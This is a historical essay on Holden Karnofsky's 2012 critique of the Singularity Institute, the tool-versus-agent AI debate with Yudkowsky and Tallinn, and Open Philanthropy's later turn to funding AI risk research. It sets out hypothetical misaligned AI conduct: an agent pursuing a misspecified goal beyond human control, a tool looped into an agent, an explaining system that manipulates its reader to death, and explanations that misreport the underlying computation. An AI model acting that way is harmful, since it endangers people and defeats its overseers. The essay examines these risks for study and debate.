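# Holden Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy's turn to AI risk, 2012–2017

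## The 2012 case against funding the Singularity Institute, and the institute's reply

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, an American organisation that researches charities and recommends a few to donors. In May 2012 he published a long argument against giving money to the Singularity Institute (SI), a small Californian nonprofit that warned of catastrophe from very powerful AI. By 2016 he had made that danger a major priority of Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he ran. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to the AI laboratory OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

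Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, grew out of GiveWell Labs, a branch of GiveWell that could consider any kind of giving. GiveWell itself had kept to areas such as international aid. Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. In 2012 it was still GiveWell Labs, and people kept asking GiveWell what it thought of the Singularity Institute.

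SI was largely the creation of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to Karnofsky's published notes from an interview with its staff in February 2011, it spent about $500,000 a year. It had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. The staff worked on decision theory, tried to publish in academic journals and looked for recruits. SI had also founded LessWrong, the web forum where nearly all of the 2012 debate took place.

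SI argued, roughly, that within 20 to 100 years someone may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer far more intelligent than people in every way that matters. It would probably act to maximise a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a score. Nobody would be able to stop it, so the future would depend on which outcomes scored well. The things people value are a tiny part of what is possible, so unless the designers took great care, the machine would in effect wipe humanity out. SI therefore wanted a theory of "Friendly" AI, whose goals are compatible with what humans want, before anyone built an AGI.

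In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion, though he doubted that SI was a good place for a donation. In the 2011 interview he agreed that an unfriendly AI would threaten human existence, but he saw no reason to think that SI's team would help. At the time he gave his own technical opinions little weight and looked instead to people who knew more about AI, most of whom ignored SI. By 2012 he had more confidence in his own opinions. After long talks with SI's supporters, he believed that his objections were not a layman's misunderstandings and that SI had published no clear answer to them.

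### A proof that nobody can test

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky began by supposing that SI had achieved everything it hoped for. It had built an AGI and had a formal argument that the AGI's utility function was Friendly, which 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked. He put the probability of disaster at more than 90 per cent if SI then switched the AGI on.

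Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for this. He relied on a generalisation that complex plans usually fail when nobody can try them, see the result and adjust. He borrowed an example from cryptography given by Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter. Researchers have spent decades proving encryption schemes secure, but some of the proven schemes still break, because the proof contains a mistake or its definition of security leaves something out. Karnofsky thought the comparison understated the risk in SI's plan. The programmers might implement their values correctly and discover that the values themselves have terrible results. Or the utility function might be sound, but the machine's model of the world might have a flaw that shows only after the machine has greatly changed its surroundings.

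In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky asked how anyone could know Karnofsky's figure of 90 per cent. He argued that human values have finite complexity and that the traps, though subtle, are limited in number. He said he had never claimed that proof would guarantee safety, only that failure was certain without it. He would be fairly relaxed about the outcome given two hundred years and no penalty for guessing wrong. That last condition concedes much of Karnofsky's case, because a project that can guess wrong without penalty has a feedback loop, which Karnofsky said was missing. But Yudkowsky was right to question the number, since Karnofsky had not derived it from anything.

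SI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, responded differently in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012). He agreed that Friendly AI is very hard and added some difficulties of his own. But he argued that if an AGI that nobody has tried to make Friendly is almost certain to be a catastrophe, a poor chance of success is better than none, so the objection counts against SI only if there is a safer way to build AGI. Muehlhauser was right about this, and Karnofsky had conceded it when he wrote that he had so far shown only that Friendliness theory could reduce the risk by a limited amount. Karnofsky's case therefore depended mostly on his claim that a safer way did exist.

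### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. It considers many routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. The program does not drive the car, and it gains nothing by misleading anyone. Karnofsky called software of this kind a tool, and contrasted it with an agent by means of two short sets of instructions:

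- **Tool:** (1) work out which action A gives the highest value of some parameter P, using a fixed set of data D; (2) report A to the user, with its likely consequences and the other actions that score well.
- **Agent:** (1) the same calculation; (2) carry out A.

If programmers can separate the two steps, they can write the reporting version and leave out the executing one. Karnofsky believed that nearly all existing software allowed this, and that people should expect AGI to allow it too. He thought a tool AGI would be enormously useful. For example, it could help people think through Friendliness and test a utility function before giving it to an agent. In his view, SI had ignored this option and was encouraging people to build the more dangerous kind of AGI. He concluded that SI's work would raise the risk of extinction if it affected that risk at all, though he thought it much more likely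 to have no effect.

Karnofsky distinguished his proposal from the "Oracle AI" that SI had discussed, which he understood as an agent locked in a box. He also tried to answer three objections in advance. If AGI comes from a program rewriting its own code, he argued, the process can stop after a set number of rounds and yield a new tool. A tool that needs more data can recommend collecting it and wait for permission. A team rushing to seize power by launching an agent will not slow down to apply Friendliness theory either, so the world would need security against such a team.

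The idea had taken shape a year earlier, in a phone call and emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) made public. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was an SI donor. Dario Amodei, who later worked at OpenAI and now heads Anthropic, was also on the call and doubted that the categories "friendly" and "unfriendly" would apply to whatever happened. Tallinn's best point was that a short program could turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly querying it for the next action and then carrying that action out. In his example, the program queries the tool for which data packets to send across the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky accepted that such a tool would be extremely dangerous, but he thought the danger came from a greedy or malicious owner, against whom research on Friendliness would not help.

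In those emails Karnofsky had also sketched his "Google Maps AGI" as a few lines of code. The program builds a utility function from the user's request, runs through all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, scores it, and reports the winner. Yudkowsky went through the sketch and counted four components that it named without explaining:

1. something that grasps what the user wants;
2. a model of the world good enough to predict what actions will do;
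3. a planner that finds good actions without examining every possible one, because there are far too many;
4. a function that explains the chosen plan to the user.

The explaining function troubled Yudkowsky most. A truthful explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a move would be a tree of billions of positions, and people may have no way to check a superhuman planner's explanation of why a DNA sequence will cure cancer. If the program must produce plans that people can understand, it will select its wording partly by its effect on the reader. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a commenter's example, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the machine answers that he will certainly die soon. The patient believes it and kills himself, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

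Strictly speaking, this example applies to a design that Karnofsky had ruled out. He wanted a fixed reporting routine that did not choose its statements for their effects. Yudkowsky answered that such a routine might not be possible, because explaining an alien plan to a person may itself require reasoning about how the person will react. This was their central disagreement, and neither could prove his side.

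Yudkowsky's argument about skills was stronger. He argued that engineers would face many of the same problems in building a tool as in building an agent, such as making a predictive model of the world and locating the user within it. He compared thinking that Friendly AI researchers had nothing to offer a tool project to thinking that someone who optimises sales for an orange company could not do it for a banana company. Even judging that tools are safer, he argued, would require people who had studied the question. If he was right, the case for tool AI did not count against having an institute of this kind, though it left open whether SI was a good one.

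He was also right that ordinary software often acts without waiting for the user's approval. Computers reallocate memory, cars apply stability control, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. People just notice the programs that make suggestions. Tool AI had not been the obvious answer for John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky or other pioneers of the field either, so SI was hardly negligent in not discussing it. But Muehlhauser, who had read a draft of Karnofsky's post, told Karnofsky that SI had not dealt with the tool question in clear writing.

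In the comments under Yudkowsky's reply, the two men tried to settle the matter using AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. Karnofsky proposed a program that would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form, and answer questions about its effects, but contain no code for carrying it out. People would inspect the output and adjust the program until the policy looked safe. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI has nothing readable to print, because it predicts its own sensory inputs with a vast mixture of programs, and nobody knows what in those programs stands for a house or a person. Asking about effects raises another problem, because every plan has countless effects and a useful answer picks out those the user cares about. A plan to free up computer storage might do so by erasing everyone's music, and a system that didn't account for the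 value people place on music might not mention it.

Karnofsky answered that developers overcome such obstacles all the time. He could read the route map Google Maps produced, for example, even though he could not read its internal calculations. Yudkowsky thought the comparison worthless. The winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms, and explaining any one of its recommendations would already be much harder. Karnofsky guessed that the engineers had good interfaces for explaining them, and asked for real cases in which the tool approach had failed. The discussion ended there. It depended on how machines that did not yet exist would work, and Karnofsky later backed away from the argument.

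### How many things have to be true

His remaining objection was that SI's scenario depended on many separate things happening. It assumed a sudden jump to AGI, although computers had so far overtaken people in one field after another. Specialised programs might change the world, or people's understanding of AI, so much that any theory from 2012 would be useless by the time it was needed. He had told Tallinn that SI's work resembled designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Intelligence and friendliness might also prove inseparable in practice. The programmers of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could judge its intelligence only by how much it helped people, so helpfulness might be built into any system that worked. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that SI's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or close to meaningless.

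Karnofsky set aside several more familiar doubts, including whether AGI was near and whether it would be as powerful as SI thought. He wrote that if those had been the only problems, he would have found SI's case strong enough to invest in.

Tallinn had already used the same kind of reasoning to defend SI in the 2011 exchange. He wrote that SI's work would be worthless only if the first AGI was a tool, the tool had no side effects, and nobody could use it to build an agent. He put the chance of all three at less than 10 per cent, based on the number of "ands" alone. Karnofsky replied that this was not exactly his position, since he thought specialised AI would probably overtake SI's work first. Each had found a real weakness in the other's forecast but could not measure how serious it was.

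SI's leaders answered that they were not relying on one scenario. They wanted a standing group of specialists who would work out which approaches to safety made sense as the technology developed. This greatly weakens the objection, but it also means that a donor would be funding the group's judgement rather than a particular theory.

### Pascal's Mugging

Some supporters told Karnofsky that the group's quality hardly mattered because, with the future of humanity at stake, even a tiny chance that SI was right would justify a gift. He called this a form of Pascal's Mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic to harm an unimaginable number of people. If that number is large enough, paying looks like the better bet, however unlikely the threat.

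His answer appeared in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). A rough estimate, he argued, should be combined with what experience teaches about how much good actions usually do, and the rougher the estimate, the less it should count. Suppose that experience gives a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that someone claims an action is worth X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance (1 for experience, 1/X² for the claim) gives

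(X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (X² + 1).

A claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so larger claims end up being worth less. This result depends on the bell curve, under which enormously valuable actions are almost impossible. A distribution that allowed for a few of them would discount big claims less steeply. Karnofsky acknowledged that he trusted his intuitions here more than the formula.

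Karnofsky did not object to small probabilities in themselves. In the comments on GiveWell's 2010 post, he wrote that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the figures. He objected to SI because he could not say that its chance of success was above any threshold at all. The philosopher Nick Beckstead replied that one can be unsure of a probability and still be confident that it exceeds some modest threshold. That is a fair point, and the question is then whether SI had shown enough to justify such confidence.

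Singularity Institute staff told Karnofsky in 2011 that others might invoke Pascal's Mugging on their behalf, but that they did not do so themselves. Yudkowsky thought the probability was not small.

### SI as an organisation

Karnofsky also questioned whether SI was any good. If its claims were as important as it said and its arguments were sound, he wrote, it should have won more impressive endorsements. Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil were associated with it, but as far as he could tell, neither shared its specific views. He also criticized SI for avoiding feedback loops. In 2011 he had suggested that it prove itself by developing something harmless that it could sell, such as speech recognition. The staff had replied that releasing knowledge generally useful for building AGI could be dangerous.

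He criticized SI's belief in its own superior rationality even more strongly. He had read most of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's series of essays on how to reason, and enjoyed them. But a person can write good essays about basketball without being able to play, and he saw no achievements that showed SI was unusually rational in practice.

Karnofsky also raised the theft of $118,803 from SI in 2009, about 22 per cent of that year's $541,080 budget. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a LessWrong contributor's review of the institute's tax filings, gives the same sum and year. Karnofsky saw a major failure of hiring or internal controls, and no satisfactory public explanation. He advised that withholding money from SI would probably serve its mission better than giving it.

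Despite his objections to the institute, Karnofsky thought reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising field for philanthropy, and GiveWell Labs had it on its agenda. He thought donors who cared about it could put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account for later grants, and wait for better organisations. Amodei and Tuna were among those who commented on his draft.

Muehlhauser, who headed SI, conceded most of the organisational charges. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, he wrote that before September 2011 SI had lacked a strategic plan, a working donor database, proper bookkeeping, and enough oversight of its accounts to notice the theft, which he dated to 2010. He said SI now had the plan and the database, published monthly progress reports, had three or four people checking its accounts, and had won court judgments to recover much of the stolen money. When a colleague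 suggested that the improvements had depended on more funding, he disagreed, saying that many had cost almost nothing and came straight out of *Nonprofits for Dummies*. He wrote that the obstacle had been "a gap in general rationality", a subject SI itself taught.

Muehlhauser still thought donors should give to SI. He argued that a Friendly AI could protect humanity from every other catastrophe, while success against some other danger would only buy time. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the other main group working on AI risk, had academic prestige, but he said SI could hire people without standard backgrounds and reach talented young mathematicians in unusual ways. He also argued that reforming SI would be easier than starting again because it already had donors and a community. As evidence of what SI could do, he cited Yudkowsky's Sequences and Harry Potter fan fiction, and the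 Singularity Summit, SI's annual conference.

Karnofsky answered that he had enjoyed all three but that they were not enough. He accepted that several of his criticisms lost force if SI's mission was as broad as its leaders now described it. But he argued that a group trying to reduce AI risk by whatever means seem best gives outsiders much less to check than a group that promises specific results on a narrow task, so its donors need much more confidence in its people. He also compared SI with every charity that asks for money, not only with other groups working on AI, because he did not accept that preventing extinction should outweigh everything else a donor might do. Muehlhauser agreed that this disagreement came from a difference in worldview, and they did not pursue it further.

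Karnofsky had promised to read up to 50,000 words of official response, and SI wrote fewer than 14,000. He had also said that more impressive achievements or endorsements might change his mind. GiveWell did not recommend SI in 2012, and Open Philanthropy did not make its first grant to MIRI until years later.

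## What changed his mind between 2013 and 2015

In September 2016 Karnofsky wrote that he had gone from sceptic to advocate. His short essay on Open Philanthropy's blog, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), linked to a much longer personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. The three issues were the danger from advanced AI, the effective altruism community (people who try to work out how to do as much good as possible), and how far to trust a plan that offers no chance to try, fail and adjust. He was reconstructing his views from memory, but readers can check much of his account against what Open Philanthropy and MIRI published along the way.

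### Why the experts were silent

In 2012 Karnofsky assumed that any important subject has experts, and that SI's staff were not the experts on AI risk. He thought that if the real experts ignored SI, they probably had strong objections they had not bothered to write down. His best guess at their objection was his own distinction between tools and agents, which friends in technical fields often found intuitive.

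GiveWell moved to San Francisco in 2013, and Karnofsky began to meet more people who worked on AI and machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. He gathered from them that most of their colleagues had no interest in MIRI's worries, or avoided the subject for fear of looking unserious. Few seemed to have concrete reasons for dismissing the danger.

His thinking had already begun to shift by October 2013, when he called a meeting with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. He brought Amodei, then a biophysics postdoc at Stanford, and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science. In the transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, he says that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained about MIRI's strategy without really knowing what it was. According to MIRI's summary of the meeting (2014), he thought academics mainly lacked "cause neutrality", a readiness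 to pick a problem because it matters most. He said there would be many good Friendly AI researchers if someone could get academics to work on the problem anyway. That explains the experts' silence without assuming they had a counterargument they hadn't shared.

Steinhardt and Amodei did have counterarguments. Both thought failures like Yudkowsky's example, an AI that maximises the number of smiling faces and so tiles the universe with them, were implausible. They also thought it should not be too hard to inspect the internal state of a question-answering AI. Yet both later advised Open Philanthropy that AI safety research could reduce the risk. Karnofsky's 2012 interpretation of experts' silence had not allowed for the possibility that an expert could reject much of MIRI's view of AI risk and still think the research worth doing.

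In January 2014 his team began a "shallow investigation" of AI risk, a brief look to decide whether a cause deserves a longer one. Over the next few months it interviewed three senior computer scientists, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Tom Dietterich of Oregon State. Karnofsky also met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser again that January, and he was already close to funding something. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) records Yudkowsky asking him how much money he would need to control before he tried to fund work on bioterror, nanotechnology and AI. Karnofsky answered that it was less than Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, had. He objected to people who decided that preventing extinction mattered most without checking whether others were already working on it. He also said that he and MIRI still disagreed about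 AI.

His colleagues were less convinced. In June 2014, Alexander Berger's *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* ranked AI third among the candidate causes, behind biosecurity and geoengineering. Berger was inclined to defer to the majority of AI researchers, who did not seem worried about powerful autonomous agents. But he had seen no rigorous public case for their lack of concern, and he thought it might be worth funding one. Karnofsky added a note to the post saying he wanted to know whether the field's inactivity reflected "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or a failure to act when action might help. He guessed the second, and hoped to make AI a priority if he was right.

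That summer Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who ran the Future of Humanity Institute, published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of AI far more capable than people. Karnofsky had skimmed it before its release. He thought it was a clearer and more careful statement of what MIRI had been saying for years, and he expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. But public figures praised it, and Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", the problem of giving a powerful AI objectives that match human values. Karnofsky's friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

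The critics did not impress Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy's staff took "The Myth of AI", a discussion on Edge.org, as representative of the case against worrying. They agreed with Russell that many contributors had missed the strongest argument for concern, which was that a machine might faithfully pursue a badly specified goal. Those contributors had instead attacked the idea of conscious machines with hostile emotions.

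Karnofsky later called the book and its reception the most dramatic influence on this part of his thinking, though his June note shows he was already leaning that way before it came out. The book did not immediately reorder the team's work. In October 2014, Open Philanthropy still listed AI among its lower-depth investigations, below biosecurity and geoengineering.

The team then paused its investigation to wait for a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico organised by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run group led by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. Karnofsky did not attend but sent Steinhardt and Howie Lempel, who managed the work on catastrophic risks. Afterwards many prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The letter linked to a list of research topics, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) later published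 as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update" and took the letter as fairly clear evidence that a wide range of experts saw real risks and useful research that could already be done.

By then Karnofsky had stopped looking for experts on the question. He concluded that no field, academic or otherwise, had the relevant expertise, because the question was both technical and social and was not relevant to any recognisable near-term problem. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom or MIRI's staff.

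Karnofsky had good grounds for dropping his 2012 hypothesis. If researchers had been holding back a decisive objection, it should have come out in response to a famous book and a conference, and Open Philanthropy had also looked for it. But the lack of a good rebuttal is much weaker evidence that the argument for danger is sound. Karnofsky himself judged which rebuttals were good, and by his own account the experts had barely considered the question, so they would not have refuted the argument even if it were wrong.

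The same difficulty appears in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the write-up of the investigation that came out in August 2015. Its staff were unsure whether the signers of the open letter had meant to endorse research on losing control of advanced AI. If they had, the staff wrote, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they had not, they had failed to engage with it, which was also a reason to err on the side of concern. As evidence that the danger is real, this cannot work. Let R be the claim that it is real and E the claim that the signers meant to endorse it. Then

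P(R) = P(R | E) × P(E) + P(R | not E) × P(not E),

so P(R) is an average of the two conditional probabilities, and they cannot both be higher than it. The reasoning makes more sense as advice on where to spend money, since a danger that the best-placed people have not examined is a better use of a grant than one they have examined carefully. For a grantmaker that may be enough. It supports paying for research without showing that the danger is likely.

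The staff also argued that human intelligence had given people power over every other species, and that a machine that learns and thinks faster than people might change too quickly for anyone to make it safe by trial and error.

### Tools and agents again

By 2016 Karnofsky thought the tool he had proposed in 2012 would be harder to build than he had assumed, because of two techniques that researchers in the field were then excited about.

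The first was reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that rewarded actions become more frequent. This training can produce a rule that maps observations directly to actions. The rule need not include forecasts of consequences or a ranking of alternatives, so an agent can be easier to build than a program that reports them, because the programmer has to build those parts separately.

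The second technique, deep learning, makes the rule hard to read. The rule is a huge collection of numbers tuned by training, and nobody chose any of them to stand for anything in particular. Google Maps had been a misleading example because people had decided what it should score. Karnofsky wrote that he had always known that agents might be easier to build than tools and that transparency might be hard to achieve, but that both had felt unlikely to him. He had also noticed that no AI researcher used his distinction between tools and agents against *Superintelligence*, so the distinction was a poor explanation for the earlier silence.

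Karnofsky did not abandon the idea of tool AI. In the 2015 write-up, staff still thought it plausible that useful tools would come before agents and change the problem. In 2016 he said only that he saw a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible.

Later systems partly supported each side. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and its early rivals mostly answered questions and left people to act on the answers, which was close to what Karnofsky had expected of general AI. In 2025 and 2026, companies built the same kind of model into agents that write and run code, use websites and work for hours on a task. These agents commonly use a short program that repeatedly prompts the model for its next action, as Tallinn had suggested in 2011.

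The writer Gwern Branwen had predicted something like this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that a system that waits for a person to approve each step will lose customers to one that doesn't, and that a system that can choose what to try or look up will also learn better. Eric Drexler of the Future of Humanity Institute, however, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very capable AI could consist of many services with bounded tasks and no single agent pursuing its own goals.

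The agents of 2025–2026 fit Branwen's prediction well, although people still mostly give them bounded tasks, as Drexler expected. Karnofsky was right that powerful general systems could start out as tools. But in 2011 he had told Tallinn that the danger lay with greedy or malicious owners, and ordinary companies turned the tools into agents because customers found agents useful. Yudkowsky has been closer to right about transparency so far, because a chat model can explain its answer, but the explanation may not describe the calculation that produced it.

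### Trusting an argument that nobody can test

Karnofsky had founded GiveWell partly because he thought charities had poor feedback loops, and he expected little from people who had only reasoning to go on. He still held this view in January 2014, when he told Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser that "the track record of visualizing where it's all going is really bad," while simply doing good things had a very good record. He therefore seems to have changed his mind about this later than about the other points, or more slowly.

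He attributed much of the change to studying history. GiveWell Labs had begun by scanning 100 claimed successes of philanthropy. He was surprised by how impressive they were, and by how many had gone roughly as planned, with little adjustment. In his own time he read about science and economic growth. Bell Labs and the American defence research agency DARPA had produced great value from risky long-term bets, with little competition or accountability. Jeremy Bentham had argued from simple premises for the abolition of slavery and equal rights for women, when many people found such conclusions repugnant.

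Survivorship bias could explain these examples, since people remember the visionaries who were right. Karnofsky answered that a few very large foundations accounted for many of the successes, so these were probably not lucky survivors from a vast number of attempts. He added that some thinkers had been right in several unrelated fields. The examples are enough to refute his old view that feedback loops are close to necessary, but they are little evidence of how often plans without feedback loops succeed, because a list of successes leaves out the failures. He called his reasons "far from conclusive" and still thought that many effective altruists gave feedback loops too little weight.

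His opinion of those people had changed too. He had known some of them since 2007, before the name "effective altruism" existed, and had enjoyed their company and their way of arguing. But he saw few accomplishments among them, suspected that his liking for their style was a weakness, and tried to become more like people who had achieved things. But as he investigated more causes, he kept moving towards the effective altruists' conclusions, on farm animal welfare and pandemics as well as AI. He decided that successful people were often too busy to think hard about such questions. He had also learned that the leading staff of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute did not rely on Pascal's Mugging. They gave positive reasons for thinking their scenarios at least 1 per cent or 10 per cent likely.

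MIRI had also become better run and more focused, which answered some of his 2012 complaints. He listed this among the lesser reasons.

Karnofsky acknowledged that his three changes of mind had influenced one another. He trusted the community more because it had seen the danger from AI early, and he took the danger more seriously partly because he trusted the community. Some of the evidence therefore counts twice, which makes the three changes weaker evidence than three independent ones would be, though it doesn't make them wrong.

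He also said that his social circle had influenced him, but called its part "relatively minor", though nobody can measure such an influence on themselves. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, the philosopher who had argued with him about small probabilities in 2012 and had since joined Open Philanthropy from the Future of Humanity Institute. Some of his exposure to the community's views came through Beckstead. His other housemates had looser ties to it, and most of his remaining contact with its members was professional. Some of his evidence about what AI researchers thought also came from friends, so it was useful but not a random sample.

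Karnofsky did not think that stubbornness or a simple fallacy had delayed his change of mind. He wrote that he had understood the arguments he rejected and had needed new observations to change his mind, though he allowed that others had informed themselves better with similar effort and had rationally disagreed with him. The record partly supports him, since he could not have seen the reaction to *Superintelligence* in 2012. But he could have asked more AI researchers what their objections were. His 2012 argument relied heavily on what experts privately thought, and the interviews with Mitchell, Russell and Dietterich came only in 2014. In 2016 he resolved to investigate strange but important-sounding ideas sooner, and to demand less proof that experts had not engaged with them.

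### The 2015 investigation and the first grant

Open Philanthropy chose causes by how much was at stake (importance), how little others were doing (neglectedness) and whether useful work was possible (tractability). By March 2015 it had no doubt that AI risk was important. It was less sure that the problem was neglected, because Elon Musk had just promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research.

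In the August write-up, staff judged it plausible that machines would match people at most mental work within the century. The dangers they described were that people might lose control of an agent with the wrong goals, and that governments or others might use AI as a weapon or for social control. Amodei suggested that AI's effect on the military balance between countries might be among the most serious and least studied risks. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had paid this risk little attention.

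The field was tiny. MIRI raised $1,237,557 in 2014, and the Future of Humanity Institute had a budget of about $1 million a year. FLI was just starting, as were a centre at Cambridge and a programme at Stanford. A funder could pay for policy studies, for training young researchers, or for technical work such as designing programs that learn what people value, detect when they are likely to be wrong, and cope with unfamiliar situations. The staff's main doubt about tractability was that the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, so later researchers, who would understand the danger better, might make the early work redundant.

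FLI meanwhile invited research proposals, with $6 million of Musk's money to spend. Nearly 300 applicants asked for a total of almost $100 million. Lempel and Amodei read the first-round applications and found more good ones than FLI could afford. Musk had also required FLI to spend his money evenly over three years, so backing any shorter projects would have left part of it unspent. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000, which allowed FLI to fund every proposal that its reviewers thought strongest. The 37 winning projects included one at MIRI and one led by Russell.

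GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) acknowledges that FLI was advising Open Philanthropy on the applications while also asking it for money, and that FLI's first estimate of how many were excellent was too high. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, which may have left deep learning under-represented. The page also discloses that Daniel Dewey, who helped FLI run the competition, was a friend and former colleague of Beckstead, who took part in the decision on the grant. That September, staff wrote in GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015) that they could have reached the same decision in less time and made more progress on hiring a biosecurity specialist.

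Karnofsky still worried that the events that had convinced him might also have convinced other funders, so that the cause was no longer neglected. Open Philanthropy therefore hired Dewey as a contractor to survey the field and find out what work it lacked. Dewey knew the field well, but he came from the Future of Humanity Institute and had helped write the research agenda that accompanied the open letter, so he was not an impartial judge of whether the field needed more money. He later became Open Philanthropy's first programme officer for AI risk.

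The survey and the team's other work that autumn and winter settled the question for Karnofsky, who had also begun to expect very powerful AI sooner. In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, he wrote that AI risk stood out "unusually strongly" on all three criteria. Dewey would work on it full-time, and Karnofsky and Beckstead would spend much of their time on it, even though this left them less time to choose other causes.

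## The 2016 case for making AI risk a priority

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined the kind of AI that concerned him and estimated how soon it might arrive. He built on that estimate in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, also from May 2016, to argue that the cause met Open Philanthropy's three criteria. The two posts make a single argument, much of which depends on the estimate.

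### Transformative AI

Karnofsky's term was "transformative AI". Roughly, it means AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. That leaves a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition, under which AI would count if it passed any one of three tests:

- The science test: AI systems could do everything that human scientists need to do, without human help, to develop some other technology that people eventually credit as the main cause of such a change.
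- The jobs test: AI systems could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of its wages, unaided and at about the cost of employing people.
- The AI technology test: surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology based on AI becomes advanced enough to be the main cause of such a change itself.

The established terms define AI by comparing its abilities with people's. Bostrom's "superintelligence" greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain, and an artificial general intelligence can do any intellectual task that a person can. Karnofsky wanted a term based on AI's effects on the world. A system that read scientific papers, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up science enormously and still be bad at most other things. Such a system would bring its own dangers and benefits, and he wanted his forecast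 to include it.

The broader term makes the forecast easier to defend because more outcomes count. But Karnofsky also wrote that the idea of a globally catastrophic accident made sense only for certain kinds of AI, not for all transformative AI. His forecast therefore includes the AI that SI had warned about but doesn't give a separate probability for it.

### The 10 per cent forecast

Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. He held this view with moderate robustness, meaning he was fairly but not highly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would also find a probability of at least 10 per cent. He was highly confident that it would find at least 1 per cent. He gave no upper limit and no date by which he thought transformative AI more likely than not.

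Karnofsky gave little weight to surveys of experts. Muehlhauser, by then at Open Philanthropy, had reviewed them and thought the most useful was one that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published in 2014. They had asked prominent AI researchers when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer for when there would be a 10 per cent chance of this was 2024, and the mean was 2034. Both were within Karnofsky's 20-year window, and he considered the survey's standard mostly stricter than his own.

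But Karnofsky thought the respondents had answered off the cuff. Their dates could be too early if enthusiasts were more likely to respond, or too late if respondents ignored how quickly money and people were entering the field. Some researchers publicly took the opposite view. Andrew Ng, for example, compared working on evil AI to working on overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky could find no systematic argument for that position.

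Karnofsky learned even less from comparisons of computers with the brain. From Muehlhauser's review, he concluded that affordable computers might already match the brain's processing power, or had a reasonable chance of doing so within 20 years. But a computer also needs the right program, and hardware trends don't show when anyone will write it.

Recent results in deep learning mattered more to him. In the ImageNet contest, where programs identify what is in photographs, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 3.6 per cent in 2015, compared with 5.1 per cent for a trained person. Error rates in transcribing speech had also fallen sharply, and in March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five. A single DeepMind design had also learned to play many Atari games at about a human level without separate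 tuning for each.

Karnofsky considered whether progress would need many specialised insights or a few general methods. He thought the evidence from neuroscience and AI research fitted either, but that deep learning was some evidence for general methods. He saw "a live possibility" that deep learning, perhaps with one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope, would be enough for transformative AI.

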